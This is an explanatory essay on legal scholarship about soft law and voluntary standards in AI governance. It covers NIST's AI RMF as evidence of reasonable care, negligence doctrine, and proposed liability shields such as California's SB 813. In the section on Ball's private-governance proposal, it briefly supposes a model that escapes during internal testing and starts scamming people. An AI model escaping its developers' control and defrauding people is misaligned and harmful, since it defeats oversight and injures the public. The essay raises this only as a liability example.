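# Legal scholars on soft law and voluntary standards in AI governance

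## What soft law is and why Gary Marchant favors it for AI

Soft law is a set of expectations about conduct that no government directly enforces. It includes technical standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct, certification programs and company pledges. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and court rulings that public authorities enforce. Soft law has a long history in fields such as genetic engineering, green building and wireless networking. Since about 2017, governments, companies and nonprofits have produced a great deal of it for artificial intelligence.

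Gary Marchant is a leading American advocate of governing AI through soft law. He is a law professor at Arizona State University and directs its Center for Law, Science and Innovation. Other scholars disagree with him, and with each other, about how well soft law works and how much weight courts and legislatures should give a firm's compliance with it.

### Where the line falls

Whether a document is soft law depends on whether it is legally enforceable, regardless of who wrote it. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organization should manage its AI systems, clearly qualifies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a nonprofit network of national standards bodies, issued it jointly with a sister body for electrical standards, and companies have no general legal duty to adopt it. But Johnson and Bowman (2021) point out in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions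 Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compliance with a technical standard becomes a legal duty once domestic or international law incorporates it.

A company pledge is soft law too, but a company that falsely claims to be keeping its pledge may break hard law. In June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven principles that the company would follow in its AI work. No agency enforces the principles themselves, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Marchant (2019) argues in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the FTC could pursue a company that publicly commits to a code and then fails to follow it.

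The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is soft law because its use is voluntary, even though a government agency wrote it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies, culture and lines of responsibility. Map means working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there. Measure means testing and tracking those risks, and Manage means deciding which to treat first and acting on them. Each function has categories and subcategories, and a company may adopt all or only some of them. NIST states that the listed actions are not a checklist, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so there is no passing score. In 2024 the agency added a companion profile for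 generative AI.

### The argument from second best

Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution and lists its faults himself: the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not, companies can use it to whitewash a problem, its language is often too vague for anyone to check compliance, and it does not reassure the public the way regulation does. He favors it anyway because, he argues, comprehensive hard law for AI will not arrive in time and something else has to fill the gap.

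Marchant starts from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than regulation can follow. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (2021), he uses nanotechnology as a warning. He recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some people insisted that only hard law could govern the field, yet in 2021 the United States still had no hard law specific to it. Alexander Mueller and Christopher Yoo of the University of Pennsylvania give an example from AI in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025). They write that European regulators spent over a year drafting the EU's AI Act on the assumption that each system would serve one purpose, and that lawmakers had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, appeared.

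All of this shows that hard law is slow, but the premise also requires soft law to be faster, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, a Brookings Institution report that is otherwise friendly to soft law, concedes that standards can take years and are not always faster than legislation. In the EU, the AI Act took about three years, from proposal in 2021 to enactment in 2024. Work on the technical standards that are to fill in its details began in May 2023, and Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, give 2026 as the projected finish, so the standards would also take about three years. A company can write a page of principles quickly, but a detailed standard takes longer because many parties must agree on it. Mueller and Yoo admit that the procedures that slow standards bodies down are often the ones that make them legitimate.

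Marchant next argues that the risks, benefits and direction of AI are all uncertain, so rules written in advance are hard to get right, and that many of the worries, such as job losses from automation or people's relationships with machines, fall outside any existing agency's jurisdiction. Mueller and Yoo add that regulators hear of advances late because they are not in company laboratories or the hallways at trade shows, and that they cannot easily hire people who know more when a new AI PhD can command as much as $800,000 a year in the private sector. This seems right, but the people with the knowledge mostly work for the firms that the rules would bind, and Mueller and Yoo accept that those firms may exploit the advantage. Regulators' limited knowledge is therefore a good reason to have industry help write the rules, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision on them.

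Standards and codes can also apply across borders, whereas a statute generally applies only within the jurisdiction that passed it. Treaties cross borders too, but Johnson and Bowman note that they take years to negotiate and bind only the states that join, which leaves out private companies. They also caution that some standards bodies charge fees to participate, which can exclude groups that cannot pay.

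Marchant concludes from these premises that soft law "may be the worst form of governance, except for all the others." He does not oppose hard law where it is feasible, and says that governments should pursue it for the "slivers" of AI that suit it. His argument therefore depends heavily on his 2019 forecast that, barring a disaster, no comprehensive regulation of AI would come for some time. The EU has since passed its AI Act, and China issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI between 2021 and 2023. The forecast has been much more accurate for the United States, where Hadfield and Clark still rated federal legislation unlikely in mid-2025, so his argument is strongest there.

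### The 634 programs

Marchant's center at Arizona State cataloged existing soft law for AI. *Soft law 2.0*, the project's own summary on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the team found 634 programs worldwide, the earliest from 2001. To be counted, a program had to fit the definition of soft law, address the governance or management of AI, and have come out by the end of 2019. The team recorded 14 variables for each program, such as origin, type and means of enforcement, and labeled the text by subject using 15 themes and 78 sub-themes.

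In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who worked with him on the database, report that about 90 percent of the programs date from 2017 to 2019. The public sector created 36 percent of the programs, a surprising share given that soft law is usually pictured as industry regulating itself. The split between government and industry varies by region. In Europe, governments acting alone issued about half the programs and private companies acting alone barely 1 percent, while in the United States each issued a little under a quarter.

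Most of the programs were also very general. Of the 634, 79 percent were recommendations, strategies or statements of principle, while only 60 were standards and 16 were certification or voluntary programs. This matters for the pacing problem because the most common kinds of soft law are also the easiest to write quickly and the hardest to hold anyone to.

About 30 percent of the programs publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The team counted employee training, internal committees and in-house "champions" for an issue as mechanisms, so the share with an outside check is presumably lower. The count stops before ChatGPT, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so it describes the first wave of AI soft law, not what firms face now.

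Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclose that the Charles Koch Foundation, a philanthropy set up by the industrialist Charles Koch, funded the Arizona State project. The same article lists Marchant as chair of a working group on the organizational governance of AI at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes standards. Marchant, one of the main scholars making the case for voluntary standards, has therefore also helped to write them. Neither the funding nor his IEEE role is a reason to doubt the count, which does not favor soft law.

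### Giving soft law teeth

Critics had already called AI principles "ethics washing", a way to look responsible while committing to little. The Arizona State figures partly support this criticism, and Marchant and his colleagues do not dispute that. They call their response "Soft Law 2.0", after an article by Marchant and Gutierrez (2023). According to the project's summary, whoever designs a program should build in, from the start, incentives for organizations to comply and mechanisms for them to show that they have. Since government will not punish violations directly, the incentives have to come from someone else who controls something the organization wants.

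Scientific journals are the best example of how outside institutions can enforce soft law. A researcher who wants to publish stem cell work in a top journal must show that it followed agreed standards, and Marchant reports that this has been a powerful incentive. Insurers could do the same by refusing liability cover to firms that have no AI risk program, as some did with nanotechnology. Marchant proposes that funders attach a code of conduct to research grants, but he cites no precedent for this.

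Business and government customers also have leverage, because they can refuse to buy from a supplier that lacks a given certificate. In March 2025 the IEEE approved standard 3119 on the procurement of AI systems. Certification has a long record in other fields. The Wi-Fi Alliance lets manufacturers use its logo only on products that meet industry standards for security and for working with other devices, and the US Green Building Council has had its LEED standards for buildings since 1993. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to avoid government intervention, as video game publishers did when they created their own rating system.

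The remaining two tools belong to hard law. The first is the FTC's power to act against companies that break their promises. The FTC has already brought cases against companies it accused of misrepresenting what their AI could do, which is close to Marchant's scenario but not the same. The second is negligence law, which makes people legally at fault for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge defendants against a standard of care, the level of caution legally required in the circumstances. A published standard can serve as evidence of that level, a use of standards Marchant has written about at length.

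These levers only partly answer the charge that soft law is toothless. They are real, but nearly all the working examples come from outside AI, and several had an easier job. Wi-Fi certification, for instance, requires little that a manufacturer would not do anyway, because the manufacturer wants its device to work with everyone else's. Marchant writes that guidelines work best when every firm gains by following them, and that following AI guidelines may mean giving up profit, such as by not deploying ways to manipulate people. In those cases the FTC and the courts are the most likely to secure compliance, so soft law then depends on hard law for its enforcement.

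### Who should make the value choices

Mueller and Yoo make a narrower case than Marchant does. They defend voluntary consensus standards, which are detailed specifications that companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups negotiate in open bodies. By the Arizona State count, standards of every kind made up less than a tenth of AI soft law in 2019. Mueller and Yoo set aside high-level principles, which in their view give little guidance on how to build or use a system. Their reasoning is again "second-best". They borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's idea of the nirvana fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a workable institution because it falls short of an ideal that nobody can build. They argue that, compared with regulators as they actually are, standards bodies have more expertise, adapt sooner and allow rival approaches to compete, as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth once did.

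Mueller and Yoo concede that voluntary standards have several weaknesses. Firms may ignore a standard against algorithmic bias because following it may cost money and bring no quick return. Civil society groups often cannot afford to take part in setting standards. Under a common definition of consensus, a body in which such groups held 15 percent of the places could in theory adopt a standard over the objections of most of them. Just reading ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, about $250. The NIST framework, which is central to much of the American discussion, is "at most, only a first step" because it leaves many technical questions unaddressed. Mueller and Yoo propose fairer voting rules, support for poorer participants, and a government that keeps the threat of regulation credible.

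Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic think that better procedure will not be enough, partly for technical reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a business to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but it lets the business decide how fair a system must be and how to measure that. This weakens the case made by Mueller and Yoo, who expect standards to turn principles into measures that others can verify, but who acknowledge that the ISO/IEC committee has so far worked mostly on management practices and terminology. Hadfield and Clark have the stronger argument about the standards that exist today. Standards can be more specific. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, but that standard spells out a binding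 regulation.

Hadfield and Clark's deeper objection is that the people who write AI standards are not democratically accountable. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. People did not need a vote to agree on the goal of preventing explosions, but they do disagree about questions that AI standards address. ISO's 2021 report on bias, for example, offers statistical measures for a harm that American law leaves to regulators, judges and juries, who are ultimately accountable to the public. Mueller and Yoo agree that a bias benchmark contains a judgment about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable, and they propose involving more kinds of people in setting standards. For Hadfield and Clark this does not solve the problem, because those people still do not answer to voters. The worry is older than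 AI governance. Eliantonio (2023), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Soft Law*, warns that soft law in the EU can undermine the role of parliaments, especially where it replaces legislation.

Hadfield and Clark propose a remedy they call regulatory markets. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete on cost and method, and the government would audit their results and could revoke their licenses. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator might go easy on its customers, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. The scheme also needs a legislature willing to make participation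 compulsory and an agency able to judge the private regulators' work, and Marchant starts from the expectation that governments will be slow to provide either.

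## Whether following NIST's framework shows reasonable care

American courts treat what an industry usually does as evidence of reasonable care, but not proof. A firm that follows the AI RMF can therefore argue that it did what careful firms do, but a court may still decide that reasonable care required more.

### The tugboats without radios

The leading case is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed weather warnings that should have sent them to shelter. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable.

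Hand found that only one coastal line supplied radios, and that the sets aboard these two tugs were private property and out of order. But a suitable receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts, not the trade, ultimately decide what care requires.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the ruling as a comparison between the cost of a radio and the cost of the cargo lost without one. Hand turned that comparison into a formula in a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent and L is the size of that loss. The formula doesn't include custom, but custom can help a jury estimate the terms. For instance,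 if other firms already take a precaution, it is probably affordable.

Courts treat published standards in much the same way. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, collected 107 cases and found that compliance was almost never conclusive and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. The sample is small, and they used ChatGPT to look for patterns and draft the analysis, which they then edited, but the result agrees with Marchant's reading of the case law.

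### A partial shield and a partial sword

Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, draws on several decades of product cases to argue that courts should allow both sides to use voluntary standards in lawsuits over self-driving cars. A defendant could cite its compliance as a sign of care (the shield), and a plaintiff could cite the defendant's failure to comply (the sword). Federal regulators have set no safety standards specific to these cars, but private bodies have written some. One of them, UL 4600, calls for a manufacturer to write a safety case, a document that lists the hazards and argues, with test results as support, that the vehicle avoids them. When Marchant wrote, no manufacturer had publicly committed to any of these standards. He hopes that an advantage in court would persuade some to do so.

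Marchant calls compliance a "partial shield" and noncompliance a "partial sword," and writes that compliance "will usually not provide a complete shield against liability." Fryc, who relies on the same cases, goes further. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a 2026 post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Fryc writes that following NIST and ISO standards "can prove dispositive in most strict liability cases relating to AI." Strict liability means liability without proof of carelessness. Neither Marchant's cases nor the survey by Hurwitz and Lu supports a claim that strong.

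*Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a South Carolina playground case that Marchant cites, illustrates the basic rule. The court called evidence of industry standards "often highly probative when defining a standard of care," which means that it helps to show what care was required but does not settle the question. The standard must also concern the danger that caused the injury. In *Lutz v. National Crane* (1994), the Montana Supreme Court accepted that a judge may keep a standard from the jury if it does not directly address the risk created by the alleged defect.

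States disagree about whether juries deciding design-defect claims may hear evidence that a manufacturer followed industry custom or standards. In these claims, the plaintiff must show that the product's design was defective but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. Many courts decide them by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness and the available alternatives. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a jury applying this test may hear evidence of industry custom. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court excluded evidence of compliance with industry standards, reasoning that compliance "does not prove any characteristic of the product" and draws the jury's attention to the manufacturer's conduct. Marchant regards Pennsylvania as an outlier.

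The Pennsylvania court's reasoning makes it harder to rely on the AI RMF, which is almost entirely about conduct. Even in California, a jury would learn little from the framework about whether a particular chatbot was safely designed. The framework is more relevant in a negligence case, where the defendant's conduct is the issue.

Marchant thinks following accepted guidance protects a firm most against punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct. These awards depend on the defendant's state of mind, and a firm that follows such guidance in good faith may still be careless but is hard to call reckless. In *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993), a federal appeals court held that proof of compliance with industry standards "serves to negate conscious disregard." Manufacturers care a great deal about this protection because, Marchant notes,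 jurors tend to be especially harsh when a product sold as a safety improvement hurts someone.

Marchant also writes that most states treat compliance as a "presumptive defense" to punitive damages, though his evidence for this is thinner. Georgia's rule comes close, but several of the other rulings he cites establish only that compliance is evidence against an award. He also lists exceptions. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a case about minivan seats, the Tennessee Supreme Court held that proof of conscious disregard for a serious risk can, in rare cases, outweigh evidence that the manufacturer's practice was common. Other courts have allowed punitive damages where a company resisted a safer design to save money, or knew of a remaining danger and did not warn of it.

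### How the AI RMF fares

Courts have no fixed test for how much weight to give a standard, but a few considerations recur in the cases discussed by Marchant and by Hurwitz and Lu. One is who wrote the standard, which favors the AI RMF. Courts give more weight to standards from recognized bodies than to those from ad hoc groups of companies, and Hurwitz and Lu think a link to government may impress juries further. The AI RMF does worse on most of the other considerations.

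The framework's biggest weakness is that it is not specific. It sets no thresholds, so a jury that learns a firm measured bias still won't know whether the system was biased. This limits what the framework can prove, but it probably would not keep the framework out of court. In *Alderman v. Wysong & Miles* (1986), a Florida appeals court held that a party who thinks a standard is too general should make that argument on cross-examination and in rebuttal.

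The framework's breadth also makes it hard to match to a particular injury. Hurwitz and Lu imagine a companion app for young people whose developer had a process for managing risk but never considered how a conversation might escalate toward self-harm. The developer could truthfully claim to have followed a framework, and the plaintiff would reply that the developer had missed the risk that led to the injury. NIST's profile for generative AI fits such a case better than the general framework does, but a court would still want to know what the developer did about that risk.

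Industry uptake matters because a published standard is not necessarily an industry custom. In *Fras v. Creative Playthings* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a jury could consider compliance with private standards only if it first found that they represented industry custom. A Wisconsin court refused to treat a ladder standard as evidence of custom because its drafting committee included people from outside the industry. Marchant calls that decision "wrong-headed" because outsiders make a standard more balanced, and he seems right. But a government agency wrote the AI RMF, so a defendant before a skeptical judge would need evidence that AI firms use it. Marchant leaves open how courts should treat a standard that only some firms have adopted, and whether they should reward those firms for acting responsibly before the rest.

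A lawyer can also attack a standard for being out of date. Version 1.0 of the framework dates from January 2023, which is a long time ago in AI. The framework's generality helps a little, because advice to identify and test for risks goes out of date more slowly than a numerical limit. Hurwitz and Lu raise the deeper problem that AI standards are too young. Custom persuades courts largely because it reflects what an industry has learned from years of accidents, and AI developers do not yet have that experience.

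Finally, someone has to establish whether the firm followed the framework. Marchant worries about this even for self-driving cars, where the standards are more technical and no outside body yet certifies compliance. The AI RMF has no passing score, so there is nothing definite to certify. An organization can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers its management system. Hurwitz and Lu expect lawsuits over standards of this kind to depend on documents, audit trails and competing experts, and to look more like disputes about corporate governance than about engineering.

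### Bryan Choi's objection

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, doubts that NIST could fix these problems by writing a better framework. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, points to the agency's history. In 1965 Congress told the agency to develop uniform federal computing standards. Over the next decade it spent nearly four-fifths of its directly appropriated funds on the job and published 27 standards, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for counties. It issued 97 more in the following decade, but the government has since withdrawn nearly all of them. The agency now offers voluntary frameworks, which tolerate a wide range of practices.

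Choi concludes that there may be no single reasonable standard of care for software. He argues that if the country's leading standards agency has retreated from uniform rules, lawmakers should not expect its frameworks to supply a standard of care. The agency's history gives this argument some support, but Choi also reports that government auditors blamed its early failures on a lack of money and staff. The record suggests both that software is hard to standardize and that the agency lacked the resources to do it.

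Choi's objection to the AI framework does not depend on the history. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) repeats a complaint from an earlier version of the NIST article that much about the framework "remains underdetermined." Its scope is extraordinarily broad, and NIST has left the evaluation of its effectiveness to future work. Two firms could follow it and take very different precautions. If one of them then hurts someone, a court cannot tell from the firm's use of the framework which precautions were reasonable.

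*AI Malpractice* is mainly about whether courts should judge AI developers as they judge doctors. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury may find a whole industry's custom unreasonable, as Judge Hand did in the tugboat case. In a malpractice case, the jury may decide only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practices, and a practice can count as customary even if only a respectable minority follows it. Choi thinks this deference to custom makes sense when the work requires judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are unavoidable, and society cannot do without the service.

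He argues that conventional software development meets all three conditions but that AI development may not. AI developers make fewer discretionary choices, he writes, because they mostly reuse existing tools and the training process sets the details of the model. Errors are also easier to measure, so experts may come to agree on baseline practices. In 2024 he did not think AI had become essential. He therefore favored strict liability for now. As society came to depend on AI, courts would move to customary care where experts must use judgment and to ordinary negligence where they agree.

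The value of following NIST's framework would change with each step. Under strict liability, it would not protect a firm from paying compensation. Under customary care, it would help only if expert witnesses testified that competent developers work this way. It could then help a great deal, because the jury could not call the custom too lax.

Hurwitz and Lu also doubt that courts will defer to AI developers as they do to doctors, but their reason is that AI engineers have no licensing system and courts mostly reserve such deference for self-regulating professions. Choi rejects that reasoning because courts began deferring to doctors before medicine had much formal education or discipline. Sharma (2025), who wants AI engineering to become a true profession, argues that a new standard of care would do little without professional institutions and a change of culture.

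### Whether the framework already has legal weight

Kierans and colleagues, who work mostly in computing and philosophy, write that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through existing negligence law, but in their next sentence they claim only "potential legal weight" for the NIST framework. They reason that American courts look to reasonable practice and not just common practice. That principle also allows a court to find the framework inadequate, so the more cautious claim is the better one. They themselves want NIST to strengthen the framework in six ways, for example by requiring firms to document how they trade one risk against another.

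There is somewhat firmer support for using the framework to show that a company was negligent than for using it as a defense. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. They add that even compliance with binding regulation is normally only evidence of care, so compliance with a voluntary framework can hardly do more. They focus on the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, where best practices are emerging, including tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse. These practices are more concrete than anything in the AI RMF, so a court may find a rival's testing program a more useful comparison than the framework.

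Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. They also warn that courts may struggle to get independent advice because many leading researchers have close ties to AI companies.

Fryc makes the strongest claim about what courts are doing now. The introduction to the post states that they "are already using frameworks like NIST's AI RMF to define the standard of care," but the body describes only how courts *can* use them. On the standard of care, the post cites two cases, *Elledge* and *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012), which concerned an accident on a ship's walkway. Both support the general rule that standards are evidence, but neither involves AI or NIST. The post also cites a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but as an example of plaintiffs treating AI as a defective product.

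Hurwitz and Lu, writing in the same year, say that courts may come to use the framework but have adopted few AI standards so far. The closest example they discuss is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The judge let Tesla refer to an industry standard that defines levels of driving automation but does not provide a method for managing risk. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. Precedents may also be slow to develop because companies settle. The parties to the Character Technologies case reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on it.

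### A worked example

A hypothetical firm sells an AI system for approving payments. It has documented all four NIST functions, with a risk policy, a list of possible failures, regular measurements and a plan for handling the worst problems. Its engineers proposed a $200,000 test that would have removed a 2 percent chance of a $20 million loss to a customer. The firm decided against it, and the loss occurred.

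In Hand's formula, B is $200,000 and P × L is 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000. The test would have cost half the expected loss, so a jury could find the firm negligent despite its paperwork. The firm's best reply would be to dispute the numbers. If the probability were 1 percent, the expected loss would equal the cost of the test, and at any lower probability the formula would favor skipping it. The jury should use the probability as it reasonably appeared beforehand, since the fact that the loss happened does not show that it was likely.

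Records kept under NIST's framework could help a firm defend against a claim for punitive damages, because they suggest that it took risk seriously. But if they show that managers knew about a flaw and skipped a test to save money, the case starts to resemble the exceptions that Marchant lists. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of creating such evidence could discourage companies from investigating their risks at all.

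The result also depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, the firm would owe compensation no matter how much the test cost. Under customary care, it might win if experts testified that competent developers do not run such tests.

Suppose a second firm ignored NIST's framework but ran the test and fixed the flaw. Most likely there would be no loss and no lawsuit. If a similar loss happened anyway, through a flaw the test could not detect, the customer could cite the firm's failure to follow the framework as evidence of negligence. But the customer would still have to identify a precaution that a reasonable firm would have taken and show that it would have prevented the loss. If a simple $10,000 review of possible failures, of the kind NIST recommends, would have exposed the second flaw, the firm could be liable for skipping the review, even if NIST had never published a framework.

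## Whether legislatures should make compliance a liability shield

Because courts treat a voluntary standard only as evidence, a firm that follows one can still lose a negligence case. A legislature can change this with a liability shield, also called a safe harbor, which limits or removes liability for firms that meet stated conditions. Since 2024, lawmakers in several American states have proposed shields for AI, and a few states have passed one. The proposals vary widely in strength.

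### Four legal effects of compliance

In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant was more likely than not careless. A statute that rewards compliance can leave that burden of proof unchanged, increase it, or make the defendant's carelessness irrelevant.

| Effect of compliance | Who has to prove what | What the injured person can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The plaintiff proves carelessness. The firm may point to its compliance in reply. | That the firm was careless, or that the standard was too weak |
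| Rebuttable presumption | The firm proves that it complied. The court then assumes reasonable care unless the plaintiff rebuts it. | That the firm was careless even though it complied |
| Affirmative defense | The firm proves each element of the defense, and then wins even if it was careless. | That the firm did not meet the conditions, or that an exception applies |
| Full immunity | The firm shows that the statute covers it, often before any trial. | That the firm or the claim falls outside the statute |

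A presumption of reasonable care does little for a firm if it disappears once the plaintiff offers some contrary evidence, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. It helps much more if the statute requires especially strong evidence to overcome it.

How much an affirmative defense differs from immunity depends mostly on what the firm has to prove. A defense that only requires a certificate works much like immunity, while one that requires the firm to show that its whole testing program met a demanding standard leaves the two sides plenty to dispute. A 2025 US Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would grant conditional immunity for certain errors by AI products. Its conditions include publishing a model card, which describes a system's training data, evaluation and limitations. This condition mainly rewards a developer for being open about its product, which is useful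 but does not by itself make the product safe.

### Marchant's proposal for the states

Marchant and Jordan Buckwald (2026), in *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, propose that states give a liability shield to AI systems that conform to "recognized comprehensive risk management standards." They think states face a dilemma. The federal government is not regulating AI, and it threatens to override the laws of states that do or to restrict their funding. Different rules in every state could also hold back innovation. But AI still causes safety, bias and privacy problems that someone has to govern. They discuss drawbacks to the shield but conclude that it is a simple step that would both promote innovation and protect the public.

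A liability shield is attractive to a state legislature because it imposes no mandate. If several states tied their shields to the same international standard, a developer could satisfy all of them with one compliance program. A shield would also give firms the incentive that Marchant has long said soft law needs.

A liability shield is hard to base on the most comprehensive standards because they are also the least definite. When compliance is only evidence, a jury can give a vague standard little weight. A shield requires a yes-or-no decision about whether the firm conformed, and the AI RMF has no passing score. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would provide a yes-or-no answer, but about the firm's management practices rather than the AI systems the proposed shield would cover.

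Marchant's earlier proposal for self-driving cars avoided much of this because its shield was only partial. Ronen Avraham, a law professor who reviewed the proposal in February 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that a jury could still find a compliant manufacturer negligent if, for example, the standard was clearly outdated or the industry had captured the body that wrote it. To address capture, Marchant would give a standard more or less weight depending on how fairly it was written. Courts can adjust that weight case by case, but a statute that names a standard in advance cannot unless it lets an agency or a judge disqualify a bad one.

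Partial compliance raises a similar problem. A manufacturer may follow some standards and not others, or only parts of one. Avraham thinks this makes litigation messy but manageable under a partial shield, since experts and juries can consider the whole pattern of compliance. A statute that gives complete protection needs a threshold, which gives firms a reason to do just enough to reach it.

### Avraham's scheme for doctors

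In earlier work, Avraham himself proposed full immunity for doctors, but with conditions that no AI shield has come close to matching. Private expert bodies would write clinical guidelines under a statutory framework, and a doctor who followed them would be fully immune from malpractice suits. The bodies would be liable if their guidelines were inefficiently dangerous. They could not defend a bad guideline by arguing that it reflected the best knowledge of its time, so they would have to keep updating it.

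Liability therefore moves from the doctor to the guideline writer. Avraham wants the writers to bear the cost of harm when a guideline is too lax and of wasted care when it is too strict. He also wants someone to settle the right level of care before an accident, because jurors who know that a patient died tend to overestimate how predictable the death was.

Avraham gives two reasons why Marchant was right to stop at a partial shield. Marchant relied on existing standards bodies and did not try to redesign their incentives. His shield also protected large manufacturers that influence the standards, whereas the medical scheme protects individual doctors, who may order needless tests for fear of being sued. Avraham warns that full immunity for such manufacturers would raise more serious concerns about capture and weak deterrence. The same objection applies at least as strongly to AI developers.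 He suggests that if standards come to carry this much legal weight, lawmakers may eventually need to consider some liability for the bodies that write them.

Avraham's scheme would be hard to apply to the standards that AI firms now use. NIST is a federal agency, and the government is generally immune from suits over its policy choices. A nonprofit standards body could be sued, but it could not pay the damages from a major AI accident and might stop writing standards to avoid the risk. The scheme would need new institutions with enough money or insurance to pay for harm caused by their advice.

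### Certification in place of compliance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government authorize and oversee private bodies that check whether developers have met a "heightened standard of care." Developers that chose to join would gain protection from tort liability (liability for wrongs such as negligence) when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. The arrangement resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, except that theirs would be compulsory.

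Ball limits the protection to the software of the most advanced AI companies. He excludes robots and self-driving cars, which he thinks existing law can handle. The protection is a safe harbor from tort suits and leaves civil rights and consumer protection law in place. The private bodies would oversee the whole company because individual models change too quickly to be a good unit of regulation.

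He explains why he singles out misuse in *Where We Are Headed, Part II*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. If one company's models become part of production in almost every industry, he argues, holding that company liable for everything its customers do would expose it to more financial risk than any firm could bear. But he thinks a developer should be liable if a model escapes during internal testing and starts scamming people. This distinction is sensible but will often be hard to apply. When a customer uses a chatbot to commit fraud, for example, the developer may also have been careless in leaving out a cheap safeguard.

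California's SB 813 began as a much broader version of the idea. Under the March 2025 text, the state attorney general would designate private certifiers, and certification at the time of an injury would be an affirmative defense to all claims for personal injury or property damage except those alleging intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), called this "near total immunity." The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, and it hoped to become one of the certifiers.

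The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Ball's proposal would have protected a developer from liability for its customers' misuse, but the first version of SB 813 also protected developers and their customers from liability for their own negligence.

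Both consumer lawyers and technology trade groups opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already give credit for meeting a good standard, so the defense would matter mainly when the standard was bad. TechNet preferred established standards bodies such as ISO and complained that the certifiers might leave out industry's perspective.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that would protect only developers. A plaintiff could have rebutted it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it would have added little to plaintiffs' existing burden. Later versions dropped the presumption too. By July 2026, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026)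 summarized it, the bill offered developers no special protection from lawsuits.

SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. The final text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Failure to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability.

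After a year and a half of amendments, California had written into statute roughly the rule that courts already apply. This set back the idea of a shield, but the law could still improve the evidence. Auditors must be free of the audited company's control and may not accept fees that depend on the result. A jury might reasonably trust such an audit more than a company's own statement that it follows NIST.

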